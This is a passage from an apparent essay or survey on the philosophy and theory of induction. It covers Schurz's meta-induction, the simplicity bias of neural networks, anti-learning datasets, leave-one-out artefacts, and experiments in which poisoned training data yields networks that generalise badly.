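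Schurz accepts this, but points out that the guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the learner can see. If the rival's predictions are available, the learner can add them to its pool and will catch up wherever the rival is best. That seems right, though the enlarged learner has a new opposite that is not in its pool. So meta-induction can protect a learner against any list of rivals, but not against all possible rivals.

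As for the no-free-lunch average, Schurz replies that weighting all infinite sequences equally gives probability zero to the entire set on which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many such sequences, and he sees no reason to rule them out in advance. (Section 3 discussed the objection to equal weights.)

None of this yet justifies ordinary induction, so Schurz adds a second step. He argues that scientific induction has so far predicted better than its accessible rivals, and so, by meta-induction, we should keep favouring it. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks this comes "remarkably close" to a justification of induction. His main reservation is that it justifies sticking with induction for now, but not induction as a general method.

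Suppose the two-prior mixture sees 1,000 repeats, and then the sequence starts to alternate. The mixture goes on expecting repeats until it has seen 1,000 switches. Over those switches it loses about 2,321 bits, while the anti-inductive prior loses 322. The guarantee still holds, because neither prior has done better than the mixture over all 2,000 symbols. But someone who had concluded after the first 1,000 symbols that the best method so far would remain the best would have been badly wrong. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) disputes Sterkenburg's conclusion. *Crossing Levels* goes further than Sterkenburg and argues that Schurz's account does not justify applying ordinary induction even to the next step.

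Goodman's riddle raises a similar difficulty. A method that predicts green emeralds and one that predicts grue emeralds have identical records until time *t*, so no weighting by past success can separate them. If they start with equal weights, the learner gives even odds on the colour of the first emerald after *t*. It will soon learn which method was right, and its regret will be small. But before *t*, only the starting weights could give it a reason to expect green.

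A guarantee for a fixed pool of methods also doesn't cover methods that people invent later. In a companion paper, Sterkenburg argues that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool. Schurz has a theorem for growing pools, as long as the number of methods grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

### What a learner needs in order to correct itself

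A learner can contain an excellent method and never benefit from it. Suppose we mix the same two priors but *divide* each weight by the probability its prior gave the latest symbol, so that the prior that predicted worse gains weight. After three repeats, the anti-inductive prior has 64/65 of the weight, and the learner gives another repeat a probability of 0.21. If the repeats continue, the learner's regret grows without limit, by about two bits per symbol. If the symbols alternate instead, it comes to expect repeats and does just as badly.

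This learner's forecasts are coherent, because section 5 showed that any choice of probabilities for the next symbol defines a coherent prior. It also outperforms the ordinary mixture on some sequences, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where it loses an average of 0.78 bits per symbol and the mixture loses 1.32. But it counts each failure of a prior in that prior's favour, so neither the run of repeats nor the alternating sequence will ever lead it to change how it weights its priors.

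The opposite problem arises when a learner weights its hypotheses properly but leaves out the right one. The blog post *Justifying Induction* imagines someone who gives a probability of one in a billion to the sun rising tomorrow, and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to its rising on all of the next 10,000 days. If it does rise tomorrow, Bayes' rule makes the second claim a billion times more probable. A reader objected that the same is true of "the sun rises tomorrow and then never again". The author replied that a sunrise the following day would refute that claim. That is right, but there is always another claim on which the sunrises stop a day later, so she may be wrong for a very long time before recovering. If she gave the 10,000-day claim a probability of exactly zero, she would never recover, because multiplying zero by a billion still gives zero.

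An anti-inductive learner can correct itself only if it already gives some weight to a method that works in its situation, keeps an accurate record of how well each method has predicted, and has a top-level rule that gives more weight to the more successful ones. That rule is itself inductive. A learner without it can't acquire it from mistakes unless it already has some other way of treating a mistake as a reason to change.

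## What patterns neural networks prefer

The learners in the earlier sections have biases that somebody wrote down, such as a rule, a prior or a list of hypotheses. A neural network's bias isn't written down, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which patterns it prefers. A network is a formula with many adjustable values, its *parameters*. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a fixed curve, the *activation function*, to each sum. Engineers start with random parameters and use *gradient descent* to change them in small steps that reduce the error on the training data.

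### Networks that can fit anything

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones and trained popular networks on it. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images. With the correct labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this is a puzzle for the theory in section 4. A network's hypothesis class is too large for the guarantees there. Counting only the hypotheses that gradient descent reaches doesn't solve the problem, because if these were a small share of the class, the networks should have had a high training error on the random labels, and they had almost none. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual methods for discouraging complex solutions, and the networks generalised only slightly worse.

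Larger networks can generalise better than smaller ones. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that as a network grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again.

Section 4 also described a learner that fits every bowl it has tasted and predicts the opposite of a good rule for all the others. A network that can fit random labels can presumably represent that pattern too, with no training errors. Training error alone therefore can't explain why networks usually learn patterns that generalise better.

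### From parameters to patterns

One explanation starts from the *parameter-function map*, which links each setting of a network's parameters to the pattern the network computes with that setting. Many settings give the same pattern, and some patterns come from far more settings than others.

A network with two parameters is enough to show this. Let *x* be 1 for hot bowls and 0 for cold ones, and suppose the network predicts "tasty" whenever *wx* + *b* is positive. We draw *w* and *b* independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The prediction for cold bowls depends on the sign of *b*, and the prediction for hot bowls on the sign of *w* + *b*. These signs differ only if *w* has the opposite sign to *b* and is larger in size. Each of these independent conditions has probability 1/2, so the signs differ with probability 1/4. "All bowls are tasty" and "no bowls are tasty" therefore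 each have probability 3/8, while "hot bowls are tasty" and "cold bowls are tasty" each have probability 1/8. The network can represent all four patterns, but it has an unintended inductive bias toward the two constant ones.

In general, the probability of a pattern *f* is the share of random parameter settings that produce it:

*P*(*f*) = probability that the network computes *f* when its parameters are random

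This is a prior in the sense of section 5. Someone who kept drawing random parameters until the network fitted the training data would be using Bayes' rule with that prior. For example, after one tasty hot bowl, the patterns that fit are "all bowls are tasty", with weight 3/8, and "hot bowls are tasty", with weight 1/8. The chance that the network predicts "tasty" for cold bowls is therefore 3/4.

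### A prior over 10³⁸ patterns

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured this prior for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways of labelling them. The researchers drew 100 million random parameter settings for networks with ten layers of 40 units. To estimate the complexity of a labelling, they wrote its 128 labels in a fixed order and applied Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method that gives low values to strings with repeated pieces. The probability of a labelling fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

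Mingard and colleagues then varied the strength of this preference. Their networks used the S-shaped *tanh* curve as the activation function. Drawing the parameters of such a network from a wider bell curve eventually makes it chaotic, so that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They compared networks whose parameters were drawn with a standard deviation of 1 to chaotic ones drawn with a standard deviation of 8. They trained each network until it made no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested it on the other 64. They also tested a learner that picks at random from the about 2 × 10¹⁹ labellings that fit the training set.

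| Learner | What random settings mostly produce | Simple targets | Very complex targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with standard deviation 1 | a nearly even spread over levels of complexity | lowest error | poor |
| Network with standard deviation 8 | complex labellings | much higher error | poor |
| Random choice among labellings that fit | complex labellings | chance | chance |

The chaotic networks are also biased toward simple labellings. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average labelling. But the average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest labellings comes up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

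The number of patterns roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, which counteracts the preference for simple ones. If the probability of each pattern halves with each bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If it fell by a factor of only 1.5 per bit, each level would have a total a third larger than the one before, and after 100 bits the total would be about three trillion times larger. A learner can therefore give every simple pattern a higher probability than any complex one and still nearly always produce a complex one.

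Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of the same work, that the preference "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of patterns. "Exactly" is a slight idealisation, since the spread measured in 2023 was only nearly even.

In a further test, this time with 100 training inputs, the researchers rejected every solution above a chosen level of complexity. The random learner's error grew in proportion to this limit, as expected from the formula in section 4, because each extra bit doubles the hypothesis class. For the network with standard deviation 1, raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference. The higher limit allowed many additional, more complex patterns that fit the data, but the network rarely produced them.

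Mingard and colleagues could also predict roughly how complex the learned patterns would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best patterns at that level fit the training data. For example, a pattern that is wrong on about 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. The predictions matched the results of 1,000 training runs well across several targets and training set sizes.

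Practical uses of networks involve far more complex inputs than seven yes-or-no values. Mingard and colleagues found a similar trend on handwritten digits and small photographs, where more chaotic networks generalised worse, although the prior for images is too large to measure in the same detail. The difference in generalisation shrank when they corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex.

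Weakening a network's preference for simple patterns makes it more like the random learner, so its performance moves toward chance. To do reliably worse than chance, it would need to prefer particular wrong answers. A general preference for complexity, which section 6 found to be barely different from no preference, doesn't make it do that.

### Choosing the activation function

Not all neural networks prefer simple patterns. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random parameters to networks with two numerical inputs and plotted each network's output as a greyscale image. They measured the images' complexity in three ways. The first was the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce the image, which is low if the brightness changes gradually. The second used polynomials instead of waves, and the third used Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures largely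 agreed.

The complexity of the images depended heavily on the activation function. With the *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, virtually all random networks produced simple images, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the parameters. With tanh or a sine wave, the images became much more complex with more layers or larger parameters.

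Part of the reason is how each curve responds to larger inputs. Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten, so the pattern keeps its shape. But tanh never exceeds 1, so increasing its input from 0.5 to 5 only raises its output from 0.46 to 0.9999, and its gentle slope becomes an abrupt step. Many such steps in succession can produce a very irregular pattern.

Widening the layers did not affect complexity, although it lets a network represent more patterns. Adding shortcuts that carry each layer's input past its activation function (*residual connections*) kept complexity low for every activation function tested. Letting a network multiply its internal values together raised complexity. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, contain both residual connections and these multiplications, and random transformers produced simple sequences.

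Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its parameters set the strength of each frequency, so random settings produce images that look like static. Gradient descent can train this network, but the researchers found the network useless in practice. They conclude that neural networks' usual preference for simplicity comes from particular components. On this view, networks generalise well partly because researchers kept the components that worked.

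### Architecture, optimiser or volume

Random networks are untrained, so their preference must come from the *architecture*, meaning the layers, connections and activation functions. Training could add another preference, because gradient descent is more likely to reach some solutions that fit the data than others.

Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example has *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 and answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights by the same amount at each step because the two inputs are equal, so it ends at (1, 1). For a new case with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the model then predicts 1. The weights (3, −1) also fit the example but predict 3. As Sterkenburg and colleagues report, Zhang and colleagues proved that for linear models with at least as many features as examples, gradient descent always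 reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Several findings suggest that gradient descent is not the main reason networks generalise. Teney and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chiang and colleagues in which methods that don't use gradients found solutions that generalised about as often as those from gradient descent. Mingard and others found in 2021 that, to a first approximation, gradient descent reaches each pattern as often as random sampling from networks that fit the training data would. In the experiments on seven inputs, gradient descent couldn't make up for the chaotic networks' weak preference.

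Drawing the parameters from a wider bell curve changes both the prior and where gradient descent starts, so that last result can't separate the two effects. The agreement with random sampling is better evidence, but it is approximate, so the optimiser may also contribute to a smaller degree.

If random search works, then solutions that generalise must take up a large share of the parameter settings that fit the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network, patterns a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large volume of the parameter space. If one of these patterns fits the data, random search is therefore likely to find one. Ebtekar and colleagues add that narrow networks are related to short programs but not identical to them,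 and that the result's implications for practical training methods remain unclear.

Architecture and volume are therefore parts of the same explanation, since the architecture determines how much volume each pattern gets.

### Short descriptions in real data

A preference for simple patterns is useful only if the true patterns are simple. As section 1 mentioned, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. Their method uses the kind of code described in section 6, so labels to which the network gives a high probability take fewer bits. A label from ten equally likely classes normally takes 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each label takes 0.15 bits, and all of them take about 7,600. Decoding the labels also requires the network, so the method saves space only if the compressed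 network and its code fit into the remaining 158,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues proved that no network of limited size can save much space on random labels once the dataset is large enough.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether an architecture's preference is useful outside the domain it was designed for. They took tables of data about subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting pictures to networks built for photographs. The pictures had no meaningful spatial structure, but the networks still generalised, and a theoretical bound accounted for most of their performance. In its basic form, the bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

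true error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *K* is the length in bits of a self-contained description of the trained network and *n* is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. For one that takes 10,000 bits, the limit is 26 points.

To study language models, researchers defined a small language of arithmetic formulas and measured the complexity of a number sequence by the size of the formula that generates it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with small formulas, and larger versions showed this preference more strongly. Language models with random parameters also showed the preference, which again suggests that it does not come only from training.

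### Tasks that reward complexity

More recent work shows that the usual preference for simple functions can be too strong. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a program to search for the best activation function for each dataset. They defined the function by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on data that the inner loop had not used. Each round began with new random parameters and a new split of the data, so the function was less likely to suit only one particular network.

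For image classification, there was almost nothing to gain. Starting from a ReLU, the search found a smooth version very similar to one engineers already use. Starting from a flat line, it found a wave-shaped curve that worked about as well.

A further experiment turned classification of the same images into regression by training the network to output the class as a number, so that a picture of a seven should give a value close to 7. Here the learned curves clearly improved accuracy. They were more irregular than those for classification, and the trained networks computed more complex functions, as measured by how much the output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples. Greater complexity went with greater accuracy in regression but not in classification.

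On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned activation functions closed this gap, and giving each column its own learned curve sometimes put the networks ahead. A possible reason is that nearby values in a column can have very different meanings. A shop's sales may change abruptly between Sunday and Monday, whereas changing one pixel rarely changes what an image shows.

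Teney and colleagues also studied images in which more than one feature gives the right answer, so a network may rely on an easy but unreliable one. Different learned curves led networks to use different features. In some arithmetic tasks, where networks often fit the training data long before they generalise, a learned curve could remove the delay.

The researchers chose these domains because they suspected that simplicity would be a poor guide there, so the results don't show how common such tasks are. Complexity also doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. On one set of house-number images, networks with different activation functions had the same complexity but different accuracy. The search also needed data from the task itself to find a suitable curve, so it moved part of the problem of choosing a bias into an outer round of learning.

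### Is there a missing theorem?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a preference for simple patterns does not yet explain why networks generalise. The theorems in section 4 concern the size of a whole hypothesis class, whereas the newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one pattern a network learns. A class of simple patterns can still be large. For example, the curves sin(*αx*) have a single adjustable number, *α*, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension. Conversely, a small class can consist entirely of complicated patterns, and the guarantees still hold.

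They add that the simplicity of a single pattern depends on the language used to describe it, and that they know of no theorem linking such simplicity to generalisation as theorems do for class size. Calling a network's preference "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use contains the length of a single trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds depend on a prior, or equivalently a code, chosen in advance. The bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be short in that code, which is again an assumption about the data. This reply seems right, so the bound does not by itself explain why networks generalise. But it is still useful after training, because an engineer who has compressed her network has a guarantee for that network, provided new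 cases come from the same distribution.

One could explain the networks' success by assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this hard to believe in general, and they point out that the assumption can't explain the success because that success is the main evidence for it. Another possibility is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third approach is to study one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025), for example, argue that networks succeed on images because real images have particular statistical regularities. The results on tabular data favour this approach, since the same preference helped with one kind of data and hurt with another.

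Ebtekar and colleagues look for a general answer. They begin with two functions on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around after 18. The functions *x* and *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 agree at 4, 8 and 11, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so class size gives no reason to prefer either.

They argue that past success can't supply the reason, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too. They illustrate this with creatures that each compute one function on these numbers and survive a day only if their output is right. Suppose the initial population contains every possible function equally often. After three days, all the survivors have been right three times, but on a new input only one in 19 will survive the fourth day, which is the rate expected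 by chance. Evolution therefore needs an initial bias as much as any other learner does. They make the same objection to Goldblum and colleagues' appeal to the simplicity of real datasets.

Their own proposal uses an idea from Schurz's work on meta-induction, that a learner only has to compete with methods it can access. They take Solomonoff's predictor from section 6 and give its programs access to everything the learner already has, such as stored data, software and the internet. A program counts as short if it is short given all of this. They prove that any rival's log-loss advantage over this predictor is at most a constant plus the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what was already available. They also prove that no short program can create such information. A program that stores the results of 1,000 evenly matched games could gain about 1,000 bits, but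 nobody can write it before the games take place.

This answers the question of which language to use better than a bare appeal to simplicity does, because the learner's existing resources determine what counts as short. But a learner with misleading resources gets the same guarantee relative to those resources. The theorem also guarantees only that no accessible rival will predict much better, not that short programs are likely to predict well, so it isn't the link between simplicity and generalisation that Sterkenburg and colleagues were looking for. And it applies to a predictor that no computer can run. Ebtekar and colleagues say there is only preliminary evidence that real networks approximate this predictor.

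## Learners that do worse than chance, by accident and by design

Neural networks usually learn patterns that generalise better than chance. But researchers have reported ordinary learners that score well below chance on unseen cases, and have deliberately built networks that fit their training data but generalise badly. Some of the low scores come from the learner and others from how it was tested.

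### Leaving one out

Suppose a learner predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty by ignoring the bowl's features and choosing the more common label in its training data. An engineer has data on 100 bowls, 50 of them tasty, and tests the learner by *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which sets aside each bowl in turn and trains the learner on the other 99. When she sets aside a tasty bowl, 49 tasty bowls and 50 others remain, so the learner predicts "not tasty". When she sets aside one that was not tasty, most of the remaining bowls are tasty and the learner predicts "tasty", so it gets all 100 bowls wrong.

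If half of the kitchen's new bowls are tasty, the same learner will classify half of them correctly. The extra errors come from the test, which changes the balance of the remaining bowls when it removes one. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch average in section 3. If coin tosses decided the 100 labels, they would split evenly only 8% of the time. With any other split, the learner's score is the share of the larger class, such as 53%, and these small gains over 50% exactly offset the zeros.

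Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that the problem also affects less crude learners. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a random case with label 1 gets a higher score than a random case with label 0. Guessing gives 0.5. If a share μ of *N* cases have label 1, removing a case with label *y* leaves a share of

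(μ*N* − *y*)/(*N* − 1)

among the others. This is slightly lower whenever the removed case is a 1. A learner that uses this share as its score therefore ranks every 1 below every 0, and has an AUC of 0 whatever the data. Using the negative of the share gives a perfect AUC of 1.

Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, tends to predict something close to the average label when the features are uninformative. On random data, its AUC averaged 0.23. The effect disappeared when Austin and colleagues also removed a random training case with the opposite label each time, so that every training set had the same balance of labels. On 49 real datasets, each cut to 50 cases, this correction raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 before the correction, and none was below 0.4 after it.

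### Data in which unlike cases look alike

Some data mislead ordinary learners even in a fair test. Kowalczyk and Chapelle (2005), in *An Analysis of the Anti-learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, use the name *anti-learning* for cases where most algorithms do well on the training data but systematically worse than chance on test data. They argue that it is a property of datasets and quite distinct from overfitting. (A learner that has only memorised noise should score about 50% on new cases, not less.)

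The simplest example is the *exclusive-or* pattern. Suppose a bowl is tasty if it is hot or salted but not both, and the learner has tasted every kind except the hot salted one. The two most similar kinds, hot unsalted and cold salted, are both tasty, so a learner that copies the nearest neighbours wrongly predicts that the hot salted bowl is tasty too. Its prediction is wrong whichever of the four kinds we leave out.

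Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, write that a model will always be wrong about whichever kind of bowl is omitted from its training data. This is true of learners that expect similar bowls to have similar labels, but a learner that assumed an exclusive-or pattern would always be right.

They also tested a larger version with eight yes-or-no features and all 256 combinations, in which changing any one feature changes the label. Naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each feature separately, scored 0% in leave-one-out testing. The majority-vote problem seems to explain this result. In the full dataset, each value of each feature occurs in half of the cases with either label. Removing a case with label 1 leaves each of its feature values in 63 of the 127 other cases with that label, but in 64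 of the 128 cases with label 0. All eight features therefore slightly favour the wrong label, as does the larger number of cases with that label.

Kowalczyk (2007), in *Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data*, has an example that doesn't depend on leaving cases out. In each round of an imaginary game, either one player wins a large amount and everyone else loses a little, or one player loses a large amount and everyone else gains a little. Some players can only be big winners and others only big losers. The learner sees all the players' results and has to say which type of round it was. With five players, three rounds might look like this:

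| Round | Results | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −1, −1, −1, −1 | big winner |
| B | −1, 4, −1, −1, −1 | big winner |
| C | 1, 1, −4, 1, 1 | big loser |

A common way to measure similarity is to multiply matching entries and add up the products. This gives −5 for A and B, which are of the same type, but +5 for A and C, which are of different types. Kowalczyk proved that a family of learners based on such comparisons misclassifies every round whose big winner or loser was not a big winner or loser in any training round. If there are 200 possible big winners and losers, half of each kind and all equally likely to come up, the learner's AUC after ten training rounds is at most 0.1.

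This is systematic failure under i.i.d. sampling, and we can describe the game without mentioning the learner's mistakes. But the failure happens only with small samples. As the training set grows, it includes more of the players, and in Kowalczyk's simulations the same learners went from almost always wrong to reliably right.

### Cancer data

In *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates*, Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013) reported anti-learning in the records of 462 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer. They wanted to distinguish stage 2 from stage 3 tumours, the stages at which the choice of treatment matters most. They tried five algorithms on three versions of the data and tested each combination in three ways. Of the 45 test accuracies, 39 were below 50% and three were above it, although the algorithms scored 80–98% on their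 training data.

The researchers then inverted the models' answers. The table shows which model they inverted for each version of the data. Each had the lowest score of the five models in one of the tests, cross-validation with the data split into ten parts (*folds*).

| Measurements per patient | Algorithm | Accuracy before inversion | Accuracy after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | support vector machine | 44.4% | 55.6% |
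| 45 | neural network | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| 35 | naive Bayes | 41.5% | 58.5% |

Sampling error could explain much of this. The percentages fit groups of 288, 172 and 164 patients with tumours at these stages. With 164 patients, a score from guessing typically varies by about four percentage points either way, and 41.5% was the lowest of five scores. The 45 results also overlap heavily, because they come from the same patients. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a finding by Combrisson and Jerbi that classifiers can reach 70% accuracy on small two-label datasets whose labels are meaningless, so chance could presumably also lower their accuracy to 30%.

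The way the test removes cases could also lower the scores. Suppose exactly half of the 164 patients had stage 2 tumours, the other half had stage 3, and a computer divided the patients into ten folds at random. A fold with more than its share of stage 2 patients leaves more stage 3 patients for training, and vice versa. A rule that ignored every measurement and predicted the more common stage in its training data would therefore score about 41% on average. Giving every fold the same mix of stages would remove this effect.

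Roadknight and colleagues argue against such explanations by noting that a neural network scored about 50% on random numbers but less than 50% on the cancer data, however many units they gave it. This is good evidence only if the random data had the same balance of labels as the cancer data. With coin-toss labels, every learner's expected accuracy is 50%, because the exact splits that produce very low scores average out with the others. Overall, the colorectal results are too weak to establish anti-learning.

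Kowalczyk found similar results in 25 patients with oesophageal cancer, of whom 11 had responded to treatment. Eight standard algorithms, using measurements of up to 9,857 genes, all had average AUCs below 0.5. He repeated the tests 20 times, but always on the same 25 patients, so the same doubts apply. He suggests that "winner take all" competition in biology could produce such data, which is plausible, but he accepts that the actual mechanism is unclear.

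### Reversing the answers

If a two-label classifier is wrong about 90% of new cases, reversing its answers gives a classifier that is right about 90% of them. So the original answers must contain information about the labels. When the two labels are equally frequent and the classifier is wrong at the same rate *e* for both, each answer provides

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits of information. This is 0.53 bits whether the error is 10% or 90%, and zero only at 50%.

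A learner can be wrong every time without using its data, by giving a fixed answer that is false. But the reverser from section 1 is wrong on both endless 1s and endless 0s. No fixed answer could be wrong about both, so the reverser must be using its data. In general, a learner that is reliably wrong across situations with different true patterns has to track those patterns in some way.

Somebody also has to discover that the answers need reversing. This is easy when the error is extreme. If a classifier is wrong 90% of the time, a test on five labelled cases has a 99% chance of showing more wrong answers than right ones. But a high score on the training data does not rule out below-chance predictions on new data. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* describes models that did well on their training data but worse than chance on test data. The researchers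 point out that reversing such predictions would help only if they could decide to do so before seeing the outcome. They treat the low scores as a lack of skill.

Kowalczyk decides in advance whether to reverse the classifier, by running cross-validation inside the training data and reversing it if the resulting AUC is below 0.5. This works well on his game, where the reversed classifier is most accurate when the sample is small. But the leave-one-out problem could also affect this check. If the features are only weakly informative, removing cases can push the AUC below 0.5, and the method would reverse a classifier that was slightly better than chance. Keeping the balance of labels constant would reduce this risk.

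Reversal is much less useful when there are many labels. If a classifier of handwritten digits is always wrong and answers "7", we know only that the digit is one of the other nine. Guessing among them gives an accuracy of 11.1%, against 10% for guessing without the classifier. With 1,000 labels, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 0.1001%. We could recover more if the mistakes followed a pattern. If the classifier always answered with the next digit up, for example, we could correct every answer by subtracting one.

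Reversal also doesn't help if we can't tell which cases the classifier gets wrong. Suppose it is right about 80% of bowls and always wrong about the other 20%. Reversing every answer would raise its error from 20% to 80%. If those 20% were the salted bowls, we could reverse only those answers, but we would need to know which bowls were salted.

### Starting from random labels

Section 8 described experiments in which networks fitted random labels perfectly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, used such networks as starting points. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, and gave each copy a random label. After a network had learned these random labels, they trained it on the original images with the correct labels. It again fitted its training data perfectly, but generalised much worse than a network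 that had started from random parameters.

The table shows results for one network, ResNet18, on small photographs in ten categories. The researchers also tried three common additions to training: randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, a penalty on large parameters, and *momentum*, which carries part of each training step into the next.

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from an ordinary start | Test accuracy after random labels |
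|---|---|---|
| No additions | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Altered images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Penalty on large parameters | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The drop from 84.8% to 56.0% is large, but the network's accuracy was still far above the 10% expected by chance. This makes sense because random labels contain no information about the correct ones, so they can make the pattern the network learns needlessly complicated but can't direct it toward wrong answers.

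Plain training then made just enough changes to fit the correct labels. It moved the parameters by about 0.2 times their final size, compared with 0.95 times from an ordinary start. Training with all three additions moved them by 12.4 times their final size. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation (methods that discourage complicated solutions) not only chooses between patterns that fit equally well, but also helps gradient descent leave a bad region and find better patterns elsewhere. They accept that they have not explained exactly how.

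### Poisoned solutions

Researchers can make a network generalise much worse by *poisoning* its training data. They add wrongly labelled examples to a correctly labelled training set and train the network until it fits both. When they test it on only the correctly labelled examples, it gets them all right, but it has also learned to give wrong answers to other cases of the same kind.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used a version that needs no specific wrong label. If *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label, training minimises

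(1 − β) × average of −log *p* on the training set + β × average of −log(1 − *p*) on the poison set.

The first part rewards correct answers, the second rewards incorrect ones, and β sets the balance between them. A large enough network can satisfy both. In a two-dimensional example, the training points were in small regions with the right label, surrounded by areas with the wrong one.

On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both fit the training set perfectly, but the ordinary one reached a test accuracy of 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%, which is still above chance for ten digits. On a two-label problem whose classes form interlocking spirals, Huang and colleagues found bad solutions near every point they checked on the path of ordinary training. These solutions had test accuracies below 53%, close to chance, but ordinary training avoided them and reached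 98.5%.

Their explanation is that bad solutions occupy very little of the parameter space. They measured how far the parameters could move in random directions before the training loss rose above a fixed level, and used these distances to estimate the volume around each solution. For the house numbers, the volumes around good solutions were at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times those around bad ones. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a region only 9% wider in every direction has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

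Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the comparison on handwritten digits and small photographs. Poisoned solutions again had smaller volumes, even when the wrong examples equalled only about 3% of the original training data. A few lightly poisoned networks trained on photographs were exceptions, which the researchers attribute to the networks' low accuracy and to errors in the volume estimates. These estimates cover only the region reachable in a straight line from the solution, and depend heavily on the widest direction sampled.

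Fan and colleagues also found that solutions with small volumes can generalise well. They compared networks trained on 60 digits with networks trained on 60,000, measuring the volumes using only the 60 digits. The networks trained on more data had much smaller volumes but test accuracies of about 98%, compared with 68% for the others. The researchers suggest that most solutions with small volumes are bad but a few are excellent. Volume can therefore explain why ordinary training misses the poisoned solutions, but it also seems to explain why training on a small dataset misses the best ones.

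### How rare are bad solutions?

Before training, a two-label network is as likely to do worse than chance as better. Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, drew a million random parameter settings and found that the networks' error rates were spread symmetrically around 1/2. The spread is symmetric because swapping the weights of the two outputs makes a network give the opposite label to every input.

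Training data break this symmetry. As in section 4, a pattern with true error *E* fits *n* random examples with probability (1 − *E*)ⁿ. For 30 examples, this is about 4% if the error is 10%, one in a billion if it is 50%, and 10⁻³⁰ if it is 90%. Call a solution bad if its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least ε, and let *g* be the share of all parameter settings whose error is within ε/2 of the lowest. Martinetz and Martinetz prove that, on average, the volume of bad solutions that fit the data is at most

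e^(−ε*n*/2) / *g*

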